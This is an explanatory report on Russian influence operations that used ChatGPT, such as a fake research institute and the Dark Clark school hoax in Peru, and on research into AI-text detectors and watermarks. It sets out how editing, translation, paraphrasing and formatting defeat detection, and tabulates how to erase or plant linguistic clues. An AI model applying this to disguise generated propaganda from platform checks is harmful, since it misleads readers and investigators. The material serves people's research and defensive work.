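Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that all 34 articles had the wrong author, though OpenAI claimed only that some did. For example, the site credited an article about the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor by Yunas Samad of Bradford University to a professor at Nottingham. It credited another, from the Migration Policy Institute, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science.

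OpenAI thought the operators wanted to make the site look legitimate with authentic material while hiding where that material came from. The Howell case may be a mix-up, because one of the article's three real authors is called Kate Hooper. After OpenAI's report, the site changed the credit to Hooper.

The site also carried polemical reports on individual countries. One described France as "opened like a safe". Another acknowledged that the United States had the highest sovereignty score in the world, then accused Donald Trump of giving away some of that autonomy in Beijing. OpenAI says its models did not generate these reports, and it is unclear whether people or another company's model wrote them.

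### The "Svetofor coalition"

From 2021 to 2024, a coalition of Social Democrats (red), Free Democrats (yellow) and Greens governed Germany. Germans called it the *Ampelkoalition*, and English speakers called it the traffic-light coalition. An article on the IBI site called it "the Svetofor coalition".

*Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian. OpenAI concluded that a Slavic speaker had probably drafted the article and that a program had translated it. Russian writers sometimes capitalize the coalition's nickname and put it in quotation marks, as if it were a proper name, which could have led a translation program to spell it in Latin letters instead of translating it. Nobody who knew the usual English term seems to have checked the result.

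OpenAI noted that several Slavic languages use the word, but the spelling fits Russian best. The Ukrainian word is *svitlofor*, the Bulgarian is *svetofar*, and Czech and Serbian use *semafor*.

An English or German writer would almost never produce this phrase by accident, so it is strong evidence of the original text's language. It is much weaker evidence of who was behind the article. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia, including a large community in Israel, where IBI says it is based. The people who copied so many academic articles could also have copied and translated a Russian commentary by someone with no connection to the institute. A model could also have written the original in Russian.

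Other traces are weaker. One of the Telegram channels, American Observer, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which suggests poor English but not a particular first language. A passage about Germany calls the country "it" and then "she". Translation from Russian could cause this, because the Russian word for Germany is feminine, but translation from French could too, for the same reason.

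### Erasing and planting language clues

The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. The posts would probably have contained few signs anyway, because a model that writes directly in English has no Russian draft to mistranslate. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that AI let the operators promote the institute without the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. The Germany article, which ChatGPT had not written, still contained such mistakes. Asking ChatGPT to correct the article would probably have removed them, but OpenAI would then have had a record of the request.

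Planting a clue is just as easy. Someone who wanted to blame Russia for a website could type "Svetofor" into an article about Germany, and the text alone would not show whether the word was planted or left by mistake. Private prompts are harder to fake convincingly, as the table shows.

| Clue | What it suggests | How to erase it | How to plant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Svetofor coalition" | A source text in Russian | Have a fluent person or a model check the English | Type one word |
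| Odd English in a channel's description | A writer or translator with poor English | Have a fluent person or a model check the English | Write badly on purpose |
| Prompts in Russian | An operator who is comfortable in Russian | Prompt in English | Use Russian consistently in private |
| Repeated requests for Russian summaries of foreign channels | Someone in the operation who needs to read them in Russian | Have a person write the summaries | Keep requesting summaries that nobody needs |

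In the IBI case, the operator who made the Telegram logos repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. A forger could have staged these requests, but only OpenAI would have seen them, and it might never have looked. The attempt to hide the Russian connection also makes a forgery less likely, because someone trying to frame Russia would want people to notice the clues.

### The institute's denial

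IBI rejected the accusations in an unsigned statement to the French newspaper Le Monde, which had reported OpenAI's findings. The Jerusalem Post quotes the institute as claiming that it publishes original research and maintains an open library of works by scholars of sovereignty "with full source attribution". The institute also said it had deliberately chosen Israel as a natural setting for independent thought.

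The site did not credit the copied articles correctly, so being an open library would not explain them. It also listed people as its experts without their agreement. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article could be downloaded from the site, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no association with the institute. The list included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. It also included Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, who had both died before the institute was founded. The site claimed the UN children's agency, UNICEF, as a partner, which UNICEF denied.

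The institute had a better argument about its links to Russia, which was that other people's use of its name or publications was not evidence of cooperation or funding. That is true, and the case against it would be weak if only strangers had shared its articles. But OpenAI also found posts generated with ChatGPT on the institute's own accounts, so the ChatGPT users must have controlled those accounts or supplied text to someone who did.

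This links the institute's publicity to the operators in Russia, but it doesn't show who ran the institute. Online traces suggest that a few real people in Israel represented it at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI said it could not determine how these people, the institute and the operators were related. They may have known about the operation, or someone may have hired them under false pretences. They may also have run the institute themselves and paid a contractor for publicity without knowing who would do the work.

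OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. Most posts had few views, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites.

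### Dark Clark and the Social Research Center

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described another Russian operation, which it called Dark Clark after a persona named Mia Clark. The operation targeted Argentina, Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru and other Latin American countries. Much of its activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and some focused on domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia.

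The operators ran the Social Research Center under the cover name Mia Clark. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators used the name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the center, many containing original research.

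The researchers apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's conclusion that they "conducted research tasks in good faith". Some of the evidence comes from internal reports by the operators, who were not always truthful. But a false name for the employer makes sense if the operators wanted to deceive the staff too.

It isn't obvious how research on Indian communities in Latin America would hurt Ukraine. The operators may have wanted to build a reputation for later use or make contacts among local experts, or they may have needed something to show their superiors. Hiding a sponsor behind a respectable organisation wasn't new. NPR reports that OpenAI compared the center to a 2020 operation that was linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency and posed as an independent news outlet.

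### Internal reports and forged documents

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior, but also to translate and edit documents. Bot Mutiny reports that in most of the cases OpenAI examined, the company did not see them using its models to make campaign material.

In a smaller part of the work, the operators used ChatGPT to fabricate "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these forgeries appeared online. According to Antoniuk, some of the claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials publicly rejected them.

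Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". OpenAI learned from their reports about activities in which ChatGPT may have played no part. If they had written the reports themselves, OpenAI would have had much less evidence. Its published cases therefore probably underrepresent operations that rely mainly on people.

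### The hoax in Peruvian schools

The operation's biggest apparent success was a hoax in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they emailed schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to the operators, some schools complied and sent photographs.

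The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland, according to NPR.

OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, which covers operations whose content is amplified by prominent figures. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. The politician's suggestion was not a change of policy, so it didn't meet the standard for Category 6.

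The rating partly depends on the operators' honesty. Press coverage confirms the event and the reaction, but the claim that a fake email caused the event comes from the operators' reports. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", as Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI still accepted that a Russian fake caused the event. The email itself, or a reply from a school, would settle the question.

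If the operators' account is accurate, most of the people who spread the story did not know they were helping an influence operation. Teachers believed they were following official instructions, and journalists could report accurately on a real event. No published evidence shows that AI wrote any of the news coverage.

### The link to Prigozhin's successors

OpenAI found signs of a connection between Dark Clark and Politology, but did not name an organisation as responsible. Politology, also known as La Compania ("The Company"), is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the mercenary group Wagner. It reportedly paid for articles in Argentine outlets.

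Some evidence suggests that Dark Clark and Politology are connected. According to Lautman, Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both operations.

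There are innocent explanations, at least in Politology's case. Operators who exaggerated their achievements might have claimed a rival's work, and they could have asked about Politology because they had read about it in the press. All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude, but did not establish that those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

Some coverage was less cautious. BlackSeaNews, a Ukrainian site, reported that Politology had conducted the campaign, and RFE/RL's Russian service attributed it to Russian special services. The second attribution could depend on a further link, since leaked documents described by Forbidden Stories indicate that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took over Politology. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Politology ran Dark Clark and, if it did, an 80% chance that the SVR was in charge. The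 chance that both are true is then only 48%.

### Honest authors in a covert operation

Suppose one of the center's researchers interviewed Indian traders in Lima, described their businesses accurately, wrote every word herself and believed all of it. Her article would still have helped the operation by making a Russian front look like an independent research organisation. The operation hid who had commissioned the work, and checking the article would not have revealed that.

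| Check | Articles copied by the Burke Institute | Articles commissioned by the Social Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector | Should find human writing | Should find human writing |
| Fact-checking | Little to find if the original was sound | Little to find if the research was sound |
| Search for copied passages | Usually finds the original | Finds nothing if the work is original |
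| Contact with the author | The author denies working with the institute | The author confirms writing the article |
| Questions about who runs the organisation | No founder or leader on its website | A trail to "Mia Clark", who doesn't exist |

A video call would probably have exposed Ervin B. Hoskins, the fake columnist in the Iranian operation, but a call to the researcher in Lima would have reached a real person who could discuss her interviews in detail. An editor would also have had to ask who hired her, and she would have honestly named Mia Clark.

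## Tests of AI-text detectors and watermarks on edited text

Dash and colleagues ran five AI-text detectors on paraphrased tweets, and the detectors did little better than guessing. Tweets are hard to classify because they contain so little text. Detectors do much better on full-length articles that come straight from a model, but influence operations often publish a mix of human and AI writing, such as a draft that a manager has corrected or an article that a chatbot has revised. Several research groups have now tested detectors on mixed text.

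### How a detector reaches a score

A probability-based detector measures how predictable a text is. It runs the text through a language model, often a small one that nobody suspects of having written it, and records how probable each word was, given the words before it. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, write the value for the word at position t as

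x[t] = log P(wₜ | all earlier words)

The simplest score is the average of these values. Language models tend to choose likely words, so machine-written text usually has a higher average than human text.

Suppose five words in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.80. If an editor replaces the third word with one that had a probability of 0.01, the average drops to −1.62, even if the other four stay the same, and the passage looks more human. One such change would hardly affect the average of a 600-word article, so the editor would have to make many. Polishing by a model has the opposite effect because it replaces a writer's unusual word choices with more likely ones.

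Other probability-based detectors measure how much the probabilities vary from word to word. Human writers more often choose a word that the model would not have predicted, which produces a sharp dip. Luo and colleagues compared this measure with the average probability on human texts that GPT-4 had polished word by word. The average gave the polished version the more machine-like score in 65% of pairs, but the variation did so in only 53%, against 50% for guessing. When GPT-4 instead completed a text with a continuous passage, the variation identified the right version in 81% of pairs. Scattered corrections preserve much of the variation in the human writing, which a long generated passage replaces.

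Developers train a classifier by showing it thousands of texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusting its internal weights until it can separate the two groups. It can pick up clues that nobody listed in advance, but it can also learn accidental differences between the groups. Edited text is hard to classify because it may resemble neither group. A third approach, which Icard and colleagues tried on CopyCop, measures how much a model changes a text when rewriting it.

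All these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a text counts as AI. A lower cut-off catches more machine text but raises the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

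### Machine drafts edited by experts

In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on AI drafts edited by people. They took 2,187 prompts that people had already answered and had one of ten openly available models answer each. Twenty-five experienced editors, all native English speakers, then checked the models' answers for factual errors, removed invented claims and repetition, and made the prose flow better.

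The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but the editors changed 70% on average. Some said rewriting a whole section could work better than fixing it piece by piece. The researchers also had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 edit the same answers, then measured how well 33 detector set-ups could tell each version from the human answers.

| Detector | Type | AUROC, unedited machine text | AUROC, edited by experts | AUROC, edited by GPT-4o |
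|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability, using Qwen2-7B | Probability-based | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Binoculars | Probability-based | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| AIGC MPU | Trained classifier | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa-base | Trained classifier | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Binoculars was a fairly useful detector before expert editing, but not much better than guessing afterwards. GPT-4o changed nearly as much of the text as the experts did, about 60%, yet Binoculars still detected most of the GPT-4o-edited versions. A model that edits another model's draft replaces likely words with other likely words, so the text stays predictable. Artemova and colleagues concluded that editing by a model doesn't significantly affect detection, but this is truer of the probability-based detectors than of the trained classifiers. The performance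 of some classifiers fell almost as much as it did after expert editing.

Length probably isn't the main reason Binoculars did worse on the human-edited answers. Short texts are harder to classify, and the editors cut the answers from an average of 216 tokens to 184, but Binoculars performed much better on the model-edited versions, which were only around 100 tokens long.

Beemo probably overstates how well a hurried operator's edits would hide an AI draft. Its editors were paid to improve each answer and rewrote most of it, whereas whoever edited the No Bell article in Ghana seems to have removed little more than the dashes. Heavier editing may not remove the model's style either. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, by the independent researcher Kirichenko (2026), describes an 81-person experiment by Baumler and colleagues (2026). Participants' edits moved the text towards their own styles,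 but it stayed closer to the model's style than to their unaided writing.

The test also used ten models that are far weaker than current ones, including Llama 2 and early versions of Gemma and Mistral, and it did not include any commercial detectors.

### Human drafts polished by a model

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (Saha and Feizi, 2025) tests detectors on the reverse case, human text polished by AI. The study used 300 human texts from before the spread of chatbots, 50 each of blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, speeches and abstracts of scientific papers. Five language models polished every text in 11 ways. Four of the requests named a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven named a share of the words, from 1% to 75%. The researchers dropped versions whose meaning had drifted too far and ran the remaining 14,400 or so through 12 detectors.

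Many detectors flagged texts far more often after even extremely minor AI polishing. In one such text, a blog post, GPT-4o added some commas, capitalised "Wednesday" and tidied the film titles.

| Detector | Reported false positive rate on untouched texts | Polishing model | Flagged after extremely minor polishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 6.8% | GPT-4o | 40.9% |
| ZeroGPT (commercial) | 3.7% | Llama 2 7B | 32.3% |
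| Pangram (commercial) | 0% | Llama 2 7B | 42.6% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 7.5% | Llama 2 7B | 64.7% |

The published false positive rates for untouched human texts may be too low. A rate of 6.8% would mean that GLTR flagged 20.5 of the 300 human texts, which is impossible. However, 6.8% matches 41 of the 600 human and AI texts in the calibration test, and most of the other published rates show the same pattern. If the researchers divided by 600, GLTR's true false positive rate was about 13.7%, and the increase after polishing was threefold rather than sixfold.

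The commercial detectors' figures also need caution because Saha and Feizi set each cut-off to give the best accuracy on their own samples. A text counted as AI if it scored just 0.01 on Pangram or 0.03 on GPTZero. With higher cut-offs, both would have flagged fewer polished texts. The commercial figures in the table also come only from texts polished by Llama 2, the oldest of the polishing models. On average, detectors flagged 45% of texts with extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, compared with 25% to 32% for the newer models.

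When a detector flags human-written text that a model has polished, it correctly identifies that a model altered the text, but the flag is wrong if it is taken to mean that a model wrote it, which is how most people would read "AI-generated".

The detectors were also poor at distinguishing light polishing from heavy polishing. One classifier, RoBERTa-large, flagged 47.7% of texts after minor polishing and 52.0% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% when the model had been told to change 1% of the words and 9.6% when it had been told to change 75%. A flag from either detector would therefore be almost no help in judging how much a chatbot had changed an article.

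The problem also occurs in Arabic and when general-purpose chatbots are used as detectors. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) describes a test in which chatbots judged whether Arabic articles were written by humans. GPT-4o correctly classified 99.2% of unedited articles as human, but only 95.3% after Llama 3 polished 10% of the text and 87.0% after it polished 25%. Llama's polishing reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy more, by almost 50%.

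### Finding the machine-written passages

A detector can try to mark which passages of an article came from a model, rather than give one verdict on the whole. *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of English and Russian texts built for this purpose, including about 27,700 that mix human and model writing. In some of these, a model had continued a human text or filled gaps in one. In others, people had edited a model's draft, and software labeled what remained of the model's writing by comparing the final version with the draft character by character.

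The researchers scored two detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right passages with few false alarms. A marked passage counted as correct if its overlap with the true passage was at least half of the text the two covered together.

| How the mixed text was made | Detector built on Mistral-7B | Detector built on the smaller mmBERT |
|---|---|---|
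| A model continued a human text | 0.855 | 0.788 |
| A model filled gaps in a human text | 0.838 | 0.826 |
| A person edited a machine text | 0.733 | 0.656 |

Human editing was the hardest case for both. When the researchers averaged over stricter standards of overlap, the scores for edited drafts fell to 0.532 and 0.458. A continuation has one boundary between human and machine text, but an editor may keep half a sentence, change three words and keep the next clause.

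The detectors found 84% of machine-written passages in texts of up to 200 words but only 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more. About 95% of the passages they did mark were machine-written. But an editor who checked a long essay would see few or no marks and might conclude that a person had written it.

These detectors were also trained on the same kinds of text used to test them. A classifier trained on the collection caught 97.9% of fully machine-written texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Detectors without this training did far worse, and Binoculars missed almost all the machine text in Russian. The training did carry over to unfamiliar models, since leaving out every model from one developer barely reduced performance on that developer's texts.

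### Newer models and Russian text

Kirichenko tested texts by more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra. The study examined what besides human editing can change a score when the author stays the same, and it included no human-edited texts.

The models wrote 1,079 Russian texts from 45 assignments. Each assignment had a neutral version, a version with strict editorial rules and a version that asked the model to avoid typical features of AI writing. Kirichenko scored the texts with a fixed index of style features, a trained classifier, a probability-based measure and another language model acting as judge. The request to avoid AI features made the texts look slightly more human on the first three measures and slightly more machine-like to the judge. Scores shifted by about 1.8 points out of 100 on the index and 0.5 on the judge's scale. The No Bell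 user's request for the style of a human journalist might likewise have made the text look more human to one detector and more machine-like to another.

A second experiment shows how a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Kirichenko built a classifier that used only the source of each text, not its wording. In the median test, it separated human from machine texts perfectly because the human texts came from websites and the machine texts from model providers. But at the usual cut-off, it labelled every human text from an unfamiliar website as AI.

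Formatting also affected the classifier's results. When Kirichenko removed the bold markers from one document without changing any words, the software that prepared the text counted some headings as ordinary prose. The estimated probability of AI authorship then fell from at least 97% to at most 23% in all six versions of the classifier that could assess the document. Replacing em dashes didn't change the classification of any of 60 documents. Results might differ for an English classifier because the dash is ordinary punctuation in Russian. Still, this test gives little reason to think that Trolling Stone's deletion of dashes would have helped its text evade a detector.

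Translation may be an even bigger obstacle to detection. Kirichenko cites a Russian-language test by Shamardina and colleagues (2024) in which detectors classified freely generated text with 99% accuracy but machine-translated text with only 62%. Doppelganger and Trolling Stone both used ChatGPT to translate articles.

### A mathematical limit

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely if human and machine writing become too similar. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

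AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. It is the largest gap between the share of machine texts and the share of human texts that any sorting rule could put in the same pile. If the rule with the largest gap puts 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts in one pile, the TV is 0.2. The TV is 0 when the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap.

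If the total variation distance between machine and human text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even the best possible detector would therefore rank a random machine text above a random human one at most 68% of the time.

The formula follows from a simpler rule, which is more useful to an editor. The share of machine texts that a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus the TV. If the TV is 0.2 and the editor accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

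The proof is undisputed, but it doesn't establish the size of the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text in real writing. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that the TV shrinks as models improve, and they found this in a toy language and across four sizes of GPT-2. But those models only imitated their training text, whereas developers train chatbots further to answer in a particular way. Kirichenko reports that Reinhart and colleagues (2025) found that differences from human grammar and rhetoric persist in larger models and grow stronger after such training. Tolstykh and colleagues found passages by leading commercial models easier to locate than those by small, older ones, partly because the detectors' training data contained fewer examples from the small models. Human editing reduces the TV more reliably than model improvement does, because an edited draft contains some human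 wording.

### More text from the same author

The limit applies to a single text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that investigators often have many texts from one source, such as all the posts on a Twitter account. If the posts are independent and all come from the same kind of author, the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts are added. The number of posts needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is measured for a single post, so if that TV is halved, investigators need about four times as many posts.

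If a stylistic feature appears in 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones, it is weak evidence of who wrote any single post. But over 100 posts, a machine-run account should show the feature about 60 times and a human account about 40. An investigator who labels an account machine-run when the count exceeds 50 will misclassify less than 3% of accounts of either kind.

This test fails on accounts that mix generated and human-written text. Some Spamouflage accounts published generated comments among posts that people seemed to have written. If half of an account's 100 posts were generated, the expected count would be 50, which is the dividing line. Editing generated drafts would also move the count towards the human figure.

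More text also can't correct a detector's bias. If a detector tends to misclassify one person's natural style as AI, checking 100 of that person's articles will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### What a flag means on a large platform

The earlier example of 1,000 submissions to a website assumed a perfect detector, but a real one misses some machine text and flags some text written without AI. A hypothetical platform has 100,000 posts, 500 of them from an influence operation. Of the rest, 20% were polished with AI.

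| Source of the posts | Number | Share flagged | Flagged posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operation | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Other users, AI-polished | 19,900 | 60% | 11,940 |
| Other users, not polished | 79,600 | 1% | 796 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 13,186 |

Only 450 of the 13,186 flagged posts, or about 3.4%, belong to the operation. Most of the others come from people who used a chatbot to improve their own writing. If nobody polished their writing with AI and the detector flagged 1% of all ordinary posts, the operation's share of flagged posts would rise to about 31%.

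The 90% detection rate is optimistic because it assumes that the operation publishes its drafts almost unedited. If editing cut the rate to 50%, only 1.9% of flagged posts would belong to the operation.

A flag still raises the chance that a post belongs to the operation from 0.5% to 3.4%. That could help an investigator decide where to look first for shared administrators or matching posting times, but it would be a very poor reason to delete the post.

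### False accusations

The example gives every unassisted writer the same 1% risk, but with real detectors the risk varies between groups of writers. Kirichenko summarises two studies of people writing in a second language. Liang and colleagues (2023) found that detectors systematically labelled English texts by non-native speakers as AI while classifying native speakers' texts correctly. Stowe and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems and found that they labelled essays by learners of English as AI more often.

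Predictable wording is a likely cause. People with smaller vocabularies rely more on common words and familiar phrases, which probability-based detectors treat as signs of machine writing. Kirichenko suggests that the circumstances of writing may explain part of the difference. Language learners often write formal essays to a set structure, and a rigid format makes anyone's prose more uniform.

The Russian results fit this suggestion but don't prove it. Kirichenko's classifier wrongly flagged a median of 6.6% of human-written scientific articles across its tests, compared with 1.3% of news stories. In the worst test, it flagged 52% of the scientific articles. The scientific articles were also the only formal texts, so the study doesn't show whether the style or the subject caused the errors.

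The choice of detector makes a large difference. In an audit of four systems by Jabarian and Imas (2025), openly available detectors mistook up to 78% of human passages for AI. With false positives limited to 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect machine text. Some people may do better than most software. Russell and colleagues (2025) found that five daily users of language models together misclassified only one of 300 English articles. By contrast, participants in a Japanese web survey recognised human writing only 31.5% of the time.

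Kirichenko points out that a wrongly accused writer has little defence, because proving authorship is harder than disputing it. Old drafts and notes may help, but an influence operation could fabricate those too.

### How a word-list watermark works

A watermark could avoid much of this unfairness, because it doesn't depend on whether a person's style resembles a machine's. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before the model chooses each token, the software applies a secret rule to the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. The lists keep changing, so readers don't notice a preference for particular words, but anyone with the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

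The detector compares that count with what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has T = 200 tokens, G = 140 of them are green, and each green list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5). Chance would produce about 100 green tokens, so z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)) = (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 100 million tries.

If an editor then replaces half the tokens with unmarked text, the 100 surviving tokens include about 70 green ones, and the 100 new tokens include about 50 by chance. The total is 120, and z falls to about 2.8. About one in 400 unmarked texts scores that high, so a platform using 2.8 as its cut-off would wrongly flag around 250 of every 100,000 human posts. A cut-off of 4 would flag fewer human posts but miss the edited text.

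A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text. An 800-token article with the same share of green tokens has a z-score of 11.3, which falls to 5.7 when half of the article is replaced. An unedited 30-token comment reaches only about 2.2. The watermark would therefore work much better on the long articles of No Bell or Bogus Bylines than on the short comments that both Fish Food and Bogus Bylines produced in batches.

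The calculation assumes that the editor replaces one continuous block. Scattered edits would lower z further, because each list depends on the preceding text, so changing a word can also spoil the evidence in the words that follow it.

### Watermarks in commercial chatbots

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text works on a related principle. It assigns secret scores to candidate tokens and chooses among them in a knockout tournament. The scores usually depend on the four preceding tokens, so detection relies on runs of five tokens, much like the five-word runs in the earlier text-matching example, and changing one word can disturb five positions. According to *Watermarking* (2026), Dathathri and colleagues (2024) evaluated the system on about 20 million live responses from Google's Gemini and found no significant drop in users' ratings. They also found that the watermark was stronger in longer texts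 and where the model had more freedom to choose its words.

When a chatbot polishes a user's draft by correcting six spelling mistakes and copying the rest, it has few word choices to make, so the result should carry little watermark. A thorough rewrite of the same draft should carry much more.

Other companies have recently followed Google in watermarking text. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a watermark for future Claude models (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). It builds on SynthID-Text and uses "low-stakes" choices between words (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*). By November, much of Claude's text carried the mark, according to Stellman (2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). In October, OpenAI said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding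 tool Codex in the EU. The company's own tests showed that editing can weaken the mark (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*).

*ByteMark* (2026) reports that SynthID and the word-list method both kept an AUROC above 0.95 after 15% of the words were deleted at random from watermarked text by three small open models. The paper notes that such a high figure doesn't guarantee that a detector will catch most edited texts at a cut-off chosen for unedited ones. Heavier changes did far more damage. *SAMark* (2026) puts SynthID's detection rate below 30%, with 1% false positives, after a model paraphrased whole paragraphs and could reorder sentences.

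On this evidence, a watermark would probably survive in an article like Trolling Stone's, where little was changed beyond removing the dashes, but it might not survive the 70% rewriting in Beemo. A surviving watermark would identify the model as well as show that the text came from a machine, because each company can use its own secret key.

A missing watermark proves much less than a detected one. Southern (2026) stresses in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that it doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from another model. CopyCop's operators ran a version of Llama on their own servers, where nobody could make them add a watermark. OpenAI's watermarking plan for the EU might also not cover ChatGPT users in Russia, Iran or Pakistan, even if they targeted European readers.

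For now, outsiders mostly can't run the check because, as Stellman explains, AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. An organisation like PeaceVoice, which received Ervin B. Hoskins's columns, would have to ask each company whether its model had produced them.

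## Detectors that estimate how much of a text AI changed

A yes-or-no detector can give an organisation like PeaceVoice the same result for a contributor who had a chatbot fix her grammar and one who had it write the whole column. Requests to change existing text are common. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of messages about writing asked the model to edit, critique or translate the user's text rather than write something new.

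Researchers have begun to measure how much of a text a model changed, where it made the changes and what role it played. An early example, *Beyond Binary* (2024), used news articles that a model had continued, rewritten or written from a headline. A detector can look for the point in a continued article where the model's text begins, but a rewritten article has no such point, because every sentence may express a person's idea in a model's words. Thai and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to label each word of such a text "human" or "AI", so they estimate the amount of editing instead.

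### EditLens: one score for the whole text

To train EditLens, the researchers needed texts that AI had edited by a known amount. They collected reviews, stories, educational web pages and news articles that people had written before chatbots became widespread. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edited these texts using 303 requests, such as "Make this more formal", most of which chatbots had written. The models also wrote matching texts from scratch, bringing the training set to about 60,000 texts.

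The researchers measured each edit by converting the original and the edited version into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating the distance between the lists. One version of the training target treats a distance of 0.03 or less as no AI editing and 0.15 or more as fully AI. In between, the score is

score = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

A distance of 0.09 is halfway between the two cut-offs that the researchers chose, so it gives a score of 0.5. That score doesn't mean that AI wrote half the words. EditLens learns to predict the score from the edited version alone, since an editor or investigator rarely has the original.

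The best version of EditLens classified texts as human-written, AI-edited or fully AI-generated with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. On the polished texts from Saha and Feizi's study, EditLens's scores rose with the amount of polishing, while Pangram's were almost always close to 0 or 1.

An outside test produced more mixed results. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) ran a smaller public version of EditLens on 273,420 AI-edited English texts. The detector classed 67.8% as edited, 27.0% as fully AI and 5.2% as human. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on their own test texts.

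The results also depended on which model had done the editing. EditLens classed 40.4% of the texts edited by Llama as fully AI, but only 11.5% of those edited by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Both models received the same texts and editing requests, though Llama may have rewritten the texts more heavily.

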